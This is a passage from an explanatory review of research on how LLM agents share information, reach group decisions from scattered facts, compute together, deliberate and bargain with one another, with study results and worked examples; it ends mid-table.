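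Most models didn't send everything, although message length was unlimited and a full list of even 20 shapes would take only a few hundred tokens. Cadet and colleagues noticed that some agents shared nothing under the first prompt, and guessed that these agents acted as if their partner could see their moves as well as their messages. They rewrote the prompt to explain that the partner would receive only the message. Even then, one GPT-4o agent wrote as if its partner could see its board, and asked it to confirm the arrangement.

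Agents may also send only part of what they know out of a habit that makes sense in other settings but not in this one. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) points out that the constraints that lead people to use several agents often make it infeasible to share everything.

An agent that sends its whole list also has to know which parts matter. When Cadet and colleagues added three false shapes to Alice's list, Claude 3.5's success rate fell from 100% to 23%, because its agents mostly assumed their own clues were right. GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 usually tried to find out which shapes didn't belong, for example by asking Bob, and still solved every puzzle.

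### Calling another agent for help

An agent that doesn't realise it needs help won't ask for it. *Tool-RoCo* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by treating other agents as tools. Its agents control two or three simulated robots that pack groceries, sort cubes, or fetch a cup and a mug. In two of the four arrangements tested, an agent can call ordinary tools such as "pick" and "open", and can also activate another agent or dismiss one it no longer needs.

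Activating and dismissing agents made up 7.09% of all tool calls. Zhang and colleagues conclude that LLM agents tend to keep trying alone rather than ask for help.

A low share of activation calls doesn't mean that agents are working alone, because an agent stays active once it has been activated. A team of three robots that starts with one active needs only two activations. If the team then makes 26 ordinary calls, activations make up 2 of its 28 calls, or 7.1%, even though all three robots are working together. Zhang and colleagues don't say what share would have been ideal. When one agent started alone and had to recruit the rest, GPT-5 completed the packing task with a share of 5.7% and failed the sorting task with 10.8%.

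Models also varied widely around the average. GPT-5 reached 26.3% on the cup-and-mug task, while GPT-4o-mini never called another agent on two of the three tasks. But GPT-4o-mini selected the right tool in fewer than 3% of its attempts in that arrangement, so it could hardly do anything, with or without help. The clearer finding is that agents very rarely dismissed a helper, since 96.42% of the cooperative calls were activations. Leaving helpers active may waste tokens, but it isn't reluctance to cooperate.

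Some of the tasks did need several robots. In the sorting task, no robot can reach every position, so the robots have to pass cubes to one another. But there is no record of when an agent needed help and whether it asked at that moment. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) checks this for agents that ask humans. Each task contains three to five gaps, each requiring a separate question, and the score penalises both unnecessary and missed questions. The penalty for unnecessary questions matters because a missing fact isn't always worth asking for, as *Ask on Demand* (2026) argues for agents that ask each other.

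In Chu and Shen's table-lookup test, the agent that knew which entry mattered spoke first, so the only useful thing it could do was name that entry. Gemma-4-E4B, a small model, did not name it in 32 of 50 exchanges. This looks like inability, since the agents had one shared question to answer and nothing to compete for.

### Why agents might hold back

One explanation is that developers train models mostly to work alone for a user. *The Collaboration Gap* tested 32 models on mazes, and many that did well alone did much worse when they had to collaborate. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to share useful facts and ask for missing ones. On a separate test, the share of private facts disclosed rose from 68.5% to 74.3% for one model, from 24.5% to 33.9% for another, and from 9.9% to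 15.3% for the third.

Lack of practice therefore seems to be part of the problem, but those gains are modest. Across three tests, agents withheld information in 18.5% of conversations before training and 18.7% after. Solo training also can't easily explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro shared so much more than o3, unless their training differed in a relevant way.

Training in reasoning might be such a difference. Li and Shirado (2025) found in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* that reasoning models cooperate less and put individual rationality first. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a reasoning model, and even a selfish agent gains nothing by withholding information in Yadav and colleagues' company.

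An agent might withhold information if it misunderstood the rules. One o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", as if sending a piece meant losing it. The published prompt tells agents to use the send action to "transfer" information and doesn't mention that the sender keeps a copy. An agent could have noticed that it kept a copy, because the pieces it sent stayed on its list. Still, some of what looks like withholding may have come from this misunderstanding. The version with automated replies shows that o3 understood how to request pieces and submit tasks, but it can't rule that out because agents in it don't decide whether to send anything. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* similarly finds that agents fail even in simple settings because they don't grasp the coordination problem and reason poorly about their partners.

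Agents may also have withheld information because they thought it was confidential, but this is harder to assess. The pieces had names such as "Department 3 budget" and "Customer segment 8 analysis", which an assistant might treat as confidential, and an agent that represents a person can have good reasons to withhold information. Yadav and colleagues' search of the private notes had no category for confidentiality, so it would have missed this motive. However, the o3 notes they quote are about bargaining, and the weaker models in AsymPuzl shared just as little when the information was only the colours of shapes.

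The setting may have encouraged rivalry. Each agent saw a board listing everyone's revenue, with its own entry marked, and a warning that other agents could alter the information they sent. Yadav and colleagues hid the board, public system messages and the agent's own earlier notes. GPT-5-mini's score rose from 39% to 57% of the optimum and o3's from 17% to 21%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 65% to 55%. Because they hid all three at once, the changes can't be attributed to the board alone.

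Using ten copies of one model probably made matters worse. When an o3 agent waits for others to send first, the other nine may be waiting too, so a moderate tendency to haggle can stop nearly all the work. One o3 agent among nine copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro might do much less damage, but Yadav and colleagues didn't test mixed teams.

Newer models may also be more forthcoming. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) found in *The Helpful Agent Problem* that agents running four late-2026 models often helped their peers without any reward. Those that didn't help mostly did nothing rather than refuse.

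## Do groups reach the right answer from scattered facts?

In Yadav and colleagues' company, every agent knew which information it needed and could look up who had it. Groups often have to decide without such a directory. Each agent knows something the others don't, and no agent knows which facts will matter. The group can then reach the wrong answer because no agent mentions the decisive facts, or because the agents draw the wrong conclusion even after sharing them.

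### Three merits against two

Suppose four agents are choosing between two offices, A and B, and every merit counts equally. A has three merits, which all four agents know. B has five, but only one is known to all four. Each agent also knows one merit of B that the others don't.

| Agent | Merits of A it knows | Merits of B it knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2 |
| 2 | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b3 |
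| 3 | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b4 |
| 4 | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b5 |
| All together | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4, b5 |

Every agent sees three merits of A and two of B, so all of them would vote for A before any discussion. Between them, however, the agents know three merits of A and five of B, so B is better. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, a situation in which the facts known to everyone favour the wrong option and the facts that only one member knows favour the right one.

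The idea comes from research on people. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) had 57 groups of four students choose among three candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good points and the other two had four each. When every student read the full profiles, the groups chose the best candidate 83% of the time. In another version, each student read only two of the best candidate's good points but all four of a rival's, although the group still had the full profiles between them. Groups with such partial information tended to choose whichever candidate most members had preferred at the start.

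Stasser and Titus attribute this to how often each fact comes up in discussion. A fact has one chance of being mentioned for each person who knows it. If each agent in the office example has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact it knows, a fact known to all four comes up 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% of the time, and a fact known to only one comes up 30% of the time. An agent that starts at three against two must hear at least two of the other three hidden merits before it prefers B. The chance of that is about 22%, but it would be about 90% if the agents mentioned 80% of what they knew.

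People also tend to argue for what they already prefer, so a member who leans towards A is less likely to bring up a merit of B. In a later experiment, Winquist and Larson (1998, *Information pooling*) asked groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on facts everyone knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how many of the facts that only one member knew were discussed.

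### Sixty-five hidden profiles

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, turned the idea into a benchmark called HiddenBench. In one of its 65 tasks, four leaders of a village must evacuate it to North Hill, East Town or West City. They all know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, which makes it look like a poor choice. Each also knows one thing that the others don't:

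- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A massive fire has blocked the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which the villagers can still reach by road. This is harder than choosing an office, because an agent that knows only about the truck has no particular reason to think its fact matters. The agents also aren't told that their information differs.

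GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the tasks. Li and colleagues kept a task only if GPT-4.1 agents got it right at least 80% of the time with all the facts, and at most 20% of the time with just one agent's share. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, running each task ten times per model. On average, 30.1% of agents chose the right option after discussion, while single agents that had all the facts from the start chose it 80.7% of the time.

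Discussion helped most models. Before discussion, 8% to 22% of agents were right, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most, from 21.7% to 67.1%, but a single Gemini 2.5 Pro agent with all the facts scored 98.1%. GPT-5 Nano's groups were no better after discussion than before.

People find these tasks hard too. Li and colleagues gave three of the tasks to groups of four people, who had 15 minutes to chat and earned a small bonus for a correct answer.

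| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 did better than people when given all the facts, but worse when it had to gather them through discussion. Discussion closed a little over half of the performance gap between partial and full information for people, and less than a third of it for GPT-4.1. The comparison covers only three tasks and one model from 2025, so it is weak evidence of how people compare with current agents.

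### Why the facts stay hidden

Li and colleagues then used GPT-4.1 and three of the tasks to find out what was going wrong. These are the shares of agents that chose correctly after discussion:

| Change to the group | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 23.3% |
| An extra agent summarises the discussion each round | 10.0% |
| Agents learn that others may have different information | 36.7% |
| Agents receive instructions to share all their information | 46.7% |
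| One of the four agents takes a dissenting stance | 49.2% |
| Every agent discloses all its facts in the first round | 96.7% |

The last result is strong evidence that GPT-4.1 agents could use the facts once they had them. It's higher than the 73.3% that agents with all the facts scored without discussion, so discussion may have corrected some mistakes once no facts were hidden. The summaries didn't help, presumably because they could include only what the agents had already mentioned.

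Telling agents to share everything is far from enough to ensure that they do. The standard prompt asked for only one or two sentences per message, which may have encouraged them to be selective, but each agent had only one unshared fact, which fit in one sentence. In groups that did badly, agents often agreed on an option before the unshared facts came up. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agents were more likely to notice that they knew different things and to ask what else was missing. One wrote, "Your point about the dam is new to me."

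More discussion didn't reliably help. Accuracy rose from 10.8% with five rounds to 23.3% with 15, then fell to 13.3% with 20, although these differences are uncertain because there were so few tasks. A single dissenter roughly doubled accuracy, but with three it fell back to 24.2%. The result with one dissenter fits Stasser and Titus's prediction that initial disagreement would bring out more information.

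Larger groups did worse, with accuracy falling from 51.4% with three agents to 2.3% with seven. If every agent's fact is essential, accuracy should fall somewhat as groups grow. For example, if each agent has an 80% chance of mentioning its fact, all the facts come up in 51% of groups of three but only 21% of groups of seven. The actual decline was much steeper. However, Li and colleagues used different tasks for different group sizes, and only five tasks for each size above four, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the decline.

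### Do more capable models close the gap?

The best result so far comes from Mythos 5, a newer model. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a test in which groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as job candidates or properties, and then voted. It ran 400 episodes with each model. A majority voted for the better option in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5, compared with 17% to 36% with the other models. Single agents with all the facts were right nearly every time.

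The other models' groups did about as well as chance. If all four agents voted by coin toss, the better option would get a majority of at least three votes 31% of the time (5 cases in 16).

Mythos 5's results show that a capable model can close most of the gap, at least in small groups with two options. Anthropic concludes that performance on these tasks "scales with model intelligence", but the other models clustered near chance, which looks more like a jump than steady progress. Mythos 5's lead may also reflect something specific in how Anthropic trained it. In HiddenBench, capability was only weakly linked to group performance. The GPT-5 models were better than the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini at using a full set of facts, but did little better in groups.

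Anthropic's percentages also don't show which part of the problem Mythos 5 solved, because they combine two requirements. An agent has to recognise that its own fact is decisive and say so, and the others have to trust that agent over the apparent consensus.

In October 2026, *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* still described current agents as unable to combine scattered observations reliably. It relied on studies published between 2023 and 2026, so it isn't new evidence against the latest models. It seems likely that the gap is closing for at least one model on small tasks, and that capability alone doesn't guarantee this.

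### When the facts need computing

In a hidden profile, a group has nearly finished once its members have shared all the facts. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks where agents must also calculate something from the facts. Unlike the agents in HiddenBench, these agents know from the start that none of them has enough information to solve the task alone.

The benchmark has 30 tasks, ten at each of three levels:

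- **Level I:** each agent can reduce its data to a short result, and one agent can combine the results. Finding the largest number is an example.
- **Level II:** each agent mainly needs something from its neighbours, as when computing a running total along a list that the agents have divided among them.
- **Level III:** any agent may need data from any other, as when sorting a list.

Liu and colleagues ran these tasks with teams of 2 to 100 agents, three open-weight models from 2025, and three ways of communicating: direct messages, broadcasts and shared files. They ran each of the 1,620 experiments once.

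One of the Level I tasks is a checksum. Every agent gets a share of a set of numbers, and all of them must submit the XOR of the whole set. XOR compares two binary numbers digit by digit and writes a 1 wherever they differ, so the XOR of 5 (101) and 3 (011) is 6 (110). An efficient team would work like this:

1. Each agent computes the XOR of its own numbers.
2. Each sends its result to one collector.
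3. The collector computes the XOR of all the results.
4. The collector sends the answer back, and every agent submits it.

With 100 agents, this takes 198 messages. But in one run, an agent contacted only 28 of the 100 agents before submitting 208, when the right answer was 114. In another, 86 agents submitted 146, and the rest submitted 11 other answers, ranging from 42 to 238.

DeepSeek-V3.1 computed the checksum correctly 6.1% of the time and found the largest number 93.3% of the time, although both tasks need the same messages. One reason may be that an agent with incomplete data can still find the largest number, but will almost never get the right checksum, which is the XOR of all the numbers. An agent with 28 of 100 equal shares of the data has a 28% chance of having the largest number, but the XOR of those shares almost never matches the XOR of the full set. XOR is also harder for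 models to compute in text than a maximum, and these agents had no calculator.

Teams did much worse as the communication became more complex and the groups grew. These are DeepSeek-V3.1's success rates, averaged over the three ways of communicating:

| Level | 2 agents | 10 agents | 50 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 85.0% | 68.7% | 38.1% | 40.6% |
| II | 61.7% | 28.3% | 17.4% | 14.3% |
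| III | 36.2% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the three models, with an overall average of 36.9%. The others averaged 16.9% and 8.2%.

Some of the decline comes from the amount of data. Each agent's share stays the same size, so a team of 100 has 50 times as much data to process as a team of two. Single agents that received all the data also got worse as it grew. On Level III, gpt-oss-120b working alone succeeded 80% of the time with two agents' worth of data, but only 10% with 100 agents' worth. Liu and colleagues say that teams of 100 lose 100% of the single agent's performance on this level, but that is a fall from 10% to zero. Teams of 50 also scored zero, compared with 26.7% for a single agent with the same data.

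The single agent does better than the team in every pair of figures the study reports for gpt-oss-120b, but the size of its lead is uncertain because the study gives different success rates for teams of two. The rate is about 62% on average in one comparison and 34.4% elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents communicate well but can't reason about what they have gathered. The agents did often find a sensible way to organise themselves. When looking for the largest number, they sent nearly all their messages to one agent without instructions to do so. But an analysis of about 300 runs, half of them successful, gives a more mixed picture of what went wrong:

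- **Submitting too early (37.2% of runs):** an agent answered before it had heard from enough of the others.
- **Disagreement (29.9%):** the agents submitted different answers.
- **Wrong calculation (28.6%):** an agent had all the data and still got the answer wrong, for instance by submitting 619 instead of 620.

Some runs had more than one of these problems. Only wrong calculation clearly shows agents failing to use data they already had. The most common failure was not collecting enough data, though this is also a reasoning failure if the agent couldn't tell that something was missing. Liu and colleagues point out that many of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers on Level I were close to the right one. Close answers don't show how much data the agents had, because a good estimate can come from only part of the data.

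Sorting shows why Level III is so hard. In an illustration from the published version, Zhang, Liu and colleagues' *SILO-BENCH* (2026), three agents hold the numbers 1 to 9 between them and each must submit the complete sorted list, but only one gets it right. If every agent sends its numbers directly to every other, three agents need 6 messages but 100 agents need 9,900. If one agent instead collected all the numbers and sent back the sorted list, 100 agents would need only 198 messages, but that agent would have to sort everything itself. Liu and colleagues found that Level III teams in which one agent became a hub never succeeded, while a third of those without a hub did. They attribute this to the hub having more data than it could handle.

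### When discussion corrects mistakes

Agents can also use messages to check each other's work. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 180 problems in which agents with different information had to agree on one plan. In a third of the problems, three agents divided up tasks such as preparing food in a cafeteria. Each agent knew its own time and skills, and part of the shared budget. The agents could talk for up to six rounds, and one of them made the final decision.

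Wang and colleagues also tested one agent that had all the information and decided alone, and all three agents discussing the problem when each had all the information. The table shows each arrangement's average score as a percentage of the best possible score. A plan that broke any limit scored zero.

| Model | Facts split, with discussion | One agent with all the facts | Everyone has all the facts, with discussion |
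|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.3% | 91.7% | 95.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5% | 79.8% | 87.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.1% | 58.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 49.7% | 40.5% | 55.0% |

Splitting the facts among the agents lowered scores by 5 to 34 points (first column versus third). When every agent had all the facts, discussion raised scores by 4 to 21 points (second column versus third). Discussion helped GPT-4.1 Mini enough that a team with split facts beat a single agent with all of them. GLM-4.7's team was also slightly ahead, but by less than the margin of error.

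In one case, a single agent calculated that a set of jobs would take a worker 7 hours when only 6 were available, then assigned them anyway. In the team, when a plan exceeded an agent's limits, that agent rejected it. Having each agent check the plan against what it knows best is a real advantage. But theTeam had several rounds, while the single agent had one chance to answer. Wang and colleagues didn't test a single agent that could use the same budget to check its own plan.

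The results were different when two agents planned a menu, each knowing only some of the available ingredients and what one of two guests liked. A team of GPT-5.1 agents scored 95.6% when preferences came as numbers, almost the same as a single agent with all the facts. When the agents had to infer preferences from incomplete descriptions of the guests, the team scored 56.0% and the single agent 90.7%. Only 60% of the team's menus were valid, while all of the single agent's were. GPT-4.1 Mini teams scored only 12.1% even when preferences came as numbers, compared with 94.6% for the single agent.

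Giving the agents a program that computes the best plan from their estimates didn't always help either. DeepSeek-V3.2's teams improved from 53.5% to 80.6% on dividing up tasks, but GPT-5.1's fell from 80.3% to 76.1%. The GPT-5.1 teams had pooled the facts well enough that the program's last suggestion would have scored 96.7% on average, but their final plan never exactly matched it. The agents tended to redo the calculation themselves and choose something worse.

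### Averaging away the expert

Something similar can happen when one member of the group knows more than the others. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave teams of four agents exercises that psychologists use with people, such as ranking 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the Moon. One agent in each team received experts' reasoning about every item. After the agents had discussed the ranking for four rounds, Pappu and colleagues measured how far the team's ranking was from the experts' ranking.

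The teams' errors were 79% larger than those of the informed agent working alone. Telling the teams which agent was the expert didn't help, and their errors were then 82% larger. Results were similar for a second survival exercise. In a third exercise, a hidden profile about candidates for student president, telling teams who the expert was may have helped somewhat, but their errors were still 74% larger than the expert's. Pappu and colleagues cite earlier research in which human groups did match their expert once they knew who it was.

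The transcripts suggest that the other agents treated the expert's view as one opinion among several. In the Moon exercise, an expert explained that a portable heater should not move up the list, because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their suits controlled temperature. In response, another agent proposed a compromise position. In two of the three exercises, teams whose members compromised more had larger errors, and teams whose members deferred to the expert had smaller ones. This is only a correlation, and agents may also compromise more when the expert argues badly.

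Teams also fell further behind their expert as they grew from two agents to four and then eight, which Pappu and colleagues call expertise dilution. They suggest that the same tendency to compromise can protect a team from a member trying to mislead it. The models in these exercises were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o Mini, which are small and old, so newer models might defer to an expert more readily.

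The study also tested stronger models on ordinary benchmarks, using teams made up of different models. Its best-known claim is that these teams fall 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member. But the "best member" here is whichever agent happens to be right on each question, so the comparison counts a question as solvable if anyone on the team got it right alone. No actual model does that well. The table compares the teams with their best single model too:

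| Benchmark | Best single model | Team | Team told who is best on each question | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

Without hints, the teams were at most two points behind their best single model on four of the five benchmarks, and clearly behind only on MATH-500. With 100 questions per benchmark, a gap of one or two points is weak evidence of a real difference. When told which member was strongest on each question, the teams beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. They could therefore use their members' expertise to some extent when told who had it, but a user would rarely know that in advance. A user who knows only which model is best overall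 would have done about as well or better by asking that model alone, at a fraction of the cost.

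## How do agents bargain when their interests differ?

Agents working together to find the right answer all benefit from sharing what they know, but an agent bargaining for a user has reason to withhold some facts. If a buyer's agent reveals the most its user would pay, the seller's agent will probably ask for that price. The two agents need to cooperate to find a good deal, but each also tries to get the larger share of its value for its own user.

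### Surplus, and how agents waste it

A side's reservation value is what it can get without a deal, so it should refuse anything worse. In a sale this becomes a reservation price, the most the buyer will pay or the least the seller will take. Suppose the buyer of a bicycle will pay up to $100 and the seller will accept as little as $60. A sale creates a surplus of $40, and the price determines how they split it. At $70, the buyer gets $30 and the seller gets $10.

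A deal is Pareto-efficient if no other deal would be better for one side without being worse for the other. Every price between $60 and $100 is efficient, because changing the price only moves money from one side to the other. An efficient deal can also harm people outside it, such as the customers of two sellers who agree to keep prices high.

Agents that bargain only over price waste surplus when they fail to agree. With two issues, they can also waste it by agreeing to a deal that is worth less in total than another they could have made. Suppose issue 1 is worth 8 points to agent A and 2 to agent B, issue 2 is worth 2 to A and 8 to B, and the agents can split either issue.

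| Deal | A's points | B's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each takes half of both issues | 4 + 1 = 5 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 10 |
| A takes issue 1, B takes issue 2 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| A takes issue 1 and half of issue 2 | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| A takes everything | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Both sides do better by trading one issue for the other than by halving both, even though halving looks fair. The three deals other than halving are all efficient, meaning that neither side could do better without the other doing worse. This is true even of the deal that leaves B with nothing, but B should refuse that deal if it could get 4 points without an agreement. The trade would then give B 4 points more than having no agreement, while halving would give it only 1 more.

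To find the trade, the agents have to learn that they care about different issues. But B can profit by pretending that issue 1 matters to it too. It might offer A three quarters of issue 1, as if this were a concession, in return for all of issue 2. A would then get 6 points and B would get 8.5. A may well accept, because it would get less if they split both issues equally.

### Telling offers from talk

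In 2024, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues built NegotiationArena, an early test of how well LLMs negotiate with each other. In conversations of several turns, agents divided shared resources, traded resources, and haggled over prices. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) review this and other early tests in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, and report that models tended to negotiate similarly across settings and often lost track of their goals or accepted offers that were clearly worse than others available.

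Free conversation is also hard to score. If an agent writes that similar bicycles usually sell for $80, it may be making an offer or just describing the market. Bergemann and colleagues therefore gave their agents separate tools for making an offer, answering one, sending a message and walking away. Only offers count, so a program can calculate how much each agent gained without interpreting the conversation.

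### A buyer who knows more than the seller

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, compared agents with ideal bargainers in 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer can resell it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high (around 80 units) or low (around 40). The two alternate offers for up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment.

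If demand is high, the best order is 80 units. These cost $2,400 to make, and the buyer can expect to sell about 76 of them, for $4,560. The surplus is therefore about $2,160, and any payment between $2,400 and $4,560 leaves both sides with a profit. If demand is low, the best order is 40 units and the surplus is about $960. A buyer with high demand has a reason to hide it, because a seller who thinks there is less to divide will ask for less.

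Game theory predicts that ideal bargainers would settle within two rounds, and in 1.25 rounds on average. If the buyer goes first, it proposes a contract that reveals the demand, and the seller accepts. If the seller goes first, it proposes a contract that suits a buyer with high demand. A buyer with high demand accepts this contract, while a buyer with low demand makes a counter-offer and they settle in the second round.

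When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and obtained 95.4% of the possible surplus, but they took an average of 2.98 rounds. The last column shows how often an agent accepted a contract with an expected loss for its own side.

| Models | Rounds | Surplus obtained | Loss-making contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0.0% |
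| GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |

Most of the loss-making contracts came from the two models that don't reason before answering, GPT-4o Mini (36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%). Gemini 2.5 Flash, which does reason first, accepted them 2.9% of the time. In about four fifths of the cases, a buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. All the agents had instructions to reject loss-making contracts. A simple program that checks the expected profit before an agent accepts would prevent them.

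Sellers caused some of the delay. When they went first, they proposed 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the two levels of demand. An order of 60 is wrong for either kind of buyer and wastes about $365 of surplus with each. The agents then had to negotiate a better quantity.

How much the extra rounds matter depends on how quickly a deal loses value. Liang and Xu told the agents that a deal would be worth less to each side with every round. At a loss of 10% per round, a deal in the third round is worth 81% of what it would be in the first. In some conditions, one side lost 60% per round. After these deductions, the agents obtained only 66.2% of the possible surplus, compared with 96.4% for ideal bargainers. Liang and Xu describe this as a stress test, since a round between LLM agents takes seconds. A company would probably lose very little by waiting for the third round, so 95.4%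 better indicates how the agents would do in practice.

### Splits closer to half

In theory, the side that loses less by waiting should get most of the surplus, because it can hold out longer. The agents gave that side the larger share, but a much smaller one than theory predicts. When the buyer lost much more by waiting than the seller did, ideal bargaining would have left the buyer with about 13% of the surplus, but the agents gave it 40.2%. When the seller lost much more, the buyer should have got about 91% but got 70.9%. All nine models leaned towards an even split. They may have picked up a concern for fairness from human writing, though the experiment can't show the cause.

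Free text also affected who gained. Agents normally wrote messages alongside their formal offers. When Liang and Xu allowed only numbers, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% with GPT-5 Mini, while surplus shifted towards the seller with Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The main patterns stayed the same, so the agents evidently didn't need free text to reach good deals here.

One likely reason is that the offers already revealed the buyers' demand. Buyers who went first asked for 77.8 units on average when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low. However, buyers with high demand sometimes posed as buyers with low demand, in an average of 13.8% of turns according to a model Liang and Xu used to classify the agents' reasoning. Text may matter more when there are several issues to negotiate, because an agent can then ask what the other side cares about.

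### Letting a solver choose the offers

An agent that knows both sides' priorities still has to turn them into a good offer. Models often do this arithmetic badly, but a linear-programming solver, a program that finds the best value of a sum under fixed limits, does it exactly. Kwon, Hae and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRA*, gave such a solver to GPT-4o agents dividing supplies for a camping trip. The agent first asks about its partner's preferences and judges whether the partner's latest offer was more generous or greedier than the one before. It then has the solver maximise

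own score + (1 − λ) × partner's score

while keeping its own score at or below a cap. The agent sets both the cap and λ, which runs from 0 to 1. Against generous partners it chose a λ of about 0.3, and against greedy ones about 0.9.

In the two-issue example, let A be the agent with the solver. With a cap of 9 and a λ of 0.3, the solver proposes the trade that gives each side 8 points. With the same cap and a λ of 0.9, it proposes that A get issue 1 and half of issue 2, which gives A 9 points and B 4. If λ were 1, the solver would ignore B's score. With a cap of 8, it could then return either the 8–8 trade or a deal that gives A 8 points and B only half a point, since A's score is the same in both. Even a selfish agent should therefore give its partner's score a little weight, because this doesn't lower its own score and makes its offer easier to accept.

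ASTRA runs the solver many times with slightly different values of λ and the cap, in case the agent has misjudged its partner. The agent then picks one of the resulting offers by estimating how likely the partner is to accept it and how well it fits a negotiating tactic. Kwon and colleagues ran each version of the agent 100 times against an ordinary GPT-4o agent:

| | With ASTRA | Without ASTRA |
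|---|---|---|
| Agent's score when they agreed | 24.31 | 20.75 |
| Partner's score when they agreed | 14.50 | 16.83 |
| Negotiations the agent left | 16% | 4% |
| Agent's score in all negotiations | 21.22 | 20.12 |
| Partner's score in all negotiations | 12.98 | 16.36 |

Kwon and colleagues emphasise that an agent with ASTRA gained 3.6 points in negotiations that ended in a deal. But the agent also walked away four times as often with ASTRA, and across all negotiations it gained only 1.1 points. Its partner lost 3.4 points, so the two together scored less. Against a partner instructed to be greedy, the agent walked away 85% of the time and averaged 7.9 points.

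These figures don't isolate the solver's effect, because the comparison removes the whole ASTRA method, including its tactics. A fairer test would remove only the solver and let the model write its own offers. Still, an agent using ASTRA can only choose among the solver's offers, so it can't replace them with worse ones, as GPT-5.1 teams tended to do with their planning program's suggestions.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people, several leading LLMs and purpose-built statistical agents in the same trading games. The statistical agents gained the most surplus by making aggressive proposals, even though other players often rejected them. People and LLMs gained similar amounts, but the LLMs traded more cautiously.

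### When one side has the better model

In the tests described so far, agents mostly faced copies of themselves or one standard opponent. People who send agents to a market will often face a different model. Bergemann and colleagues, most of them at Yale, had five models sell each other goods taken from Craigslist and Amazon listings. Every model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. This table shows the average share of the surplus that each model got when a deal was possible and the agents reached one:

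| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% |

Sellers generally did better than buyers, probably because they always named the first price. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its reservation price, compared with about twice for the other models. It then cut the gap between its asking price and its reservation price by an average of 55% per round. With a reservation price of $100, it would start at about $304, then ask for $192 and then $141.

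Despite such high demands, o3 also closed the most deals, at 95.6% as a seller and 98.0% as a buyer. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the largest concessions as a buyer, yet it closed the fewest deals (86.4%) and got the smallest share. These are only associations across five models, and nobody tested the same model with different opening prices. All the agents had the same written advice, which included opening aggressively and pacing their concessions, so the ranking partly reflects how well each model followed it.

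A strong opponent could also push an agent past its limit. In a third of the negotiations, the buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum acceptable price, so the right outcome was no deal. Against o3 buyers, GPT-4.1 sold below its minimum in 11.5% of these cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. As a buyer, o3 exceeded its maximum at most 0.5% of the time.

Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) describes the five models as "leading", but all of them date from 2025. Liang and Xu's results with somewhat newer models show that the better model can depend on the role. The table gives the buyer's share of the surplus in every pairing of three models:

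| Buyer | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini 3 Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
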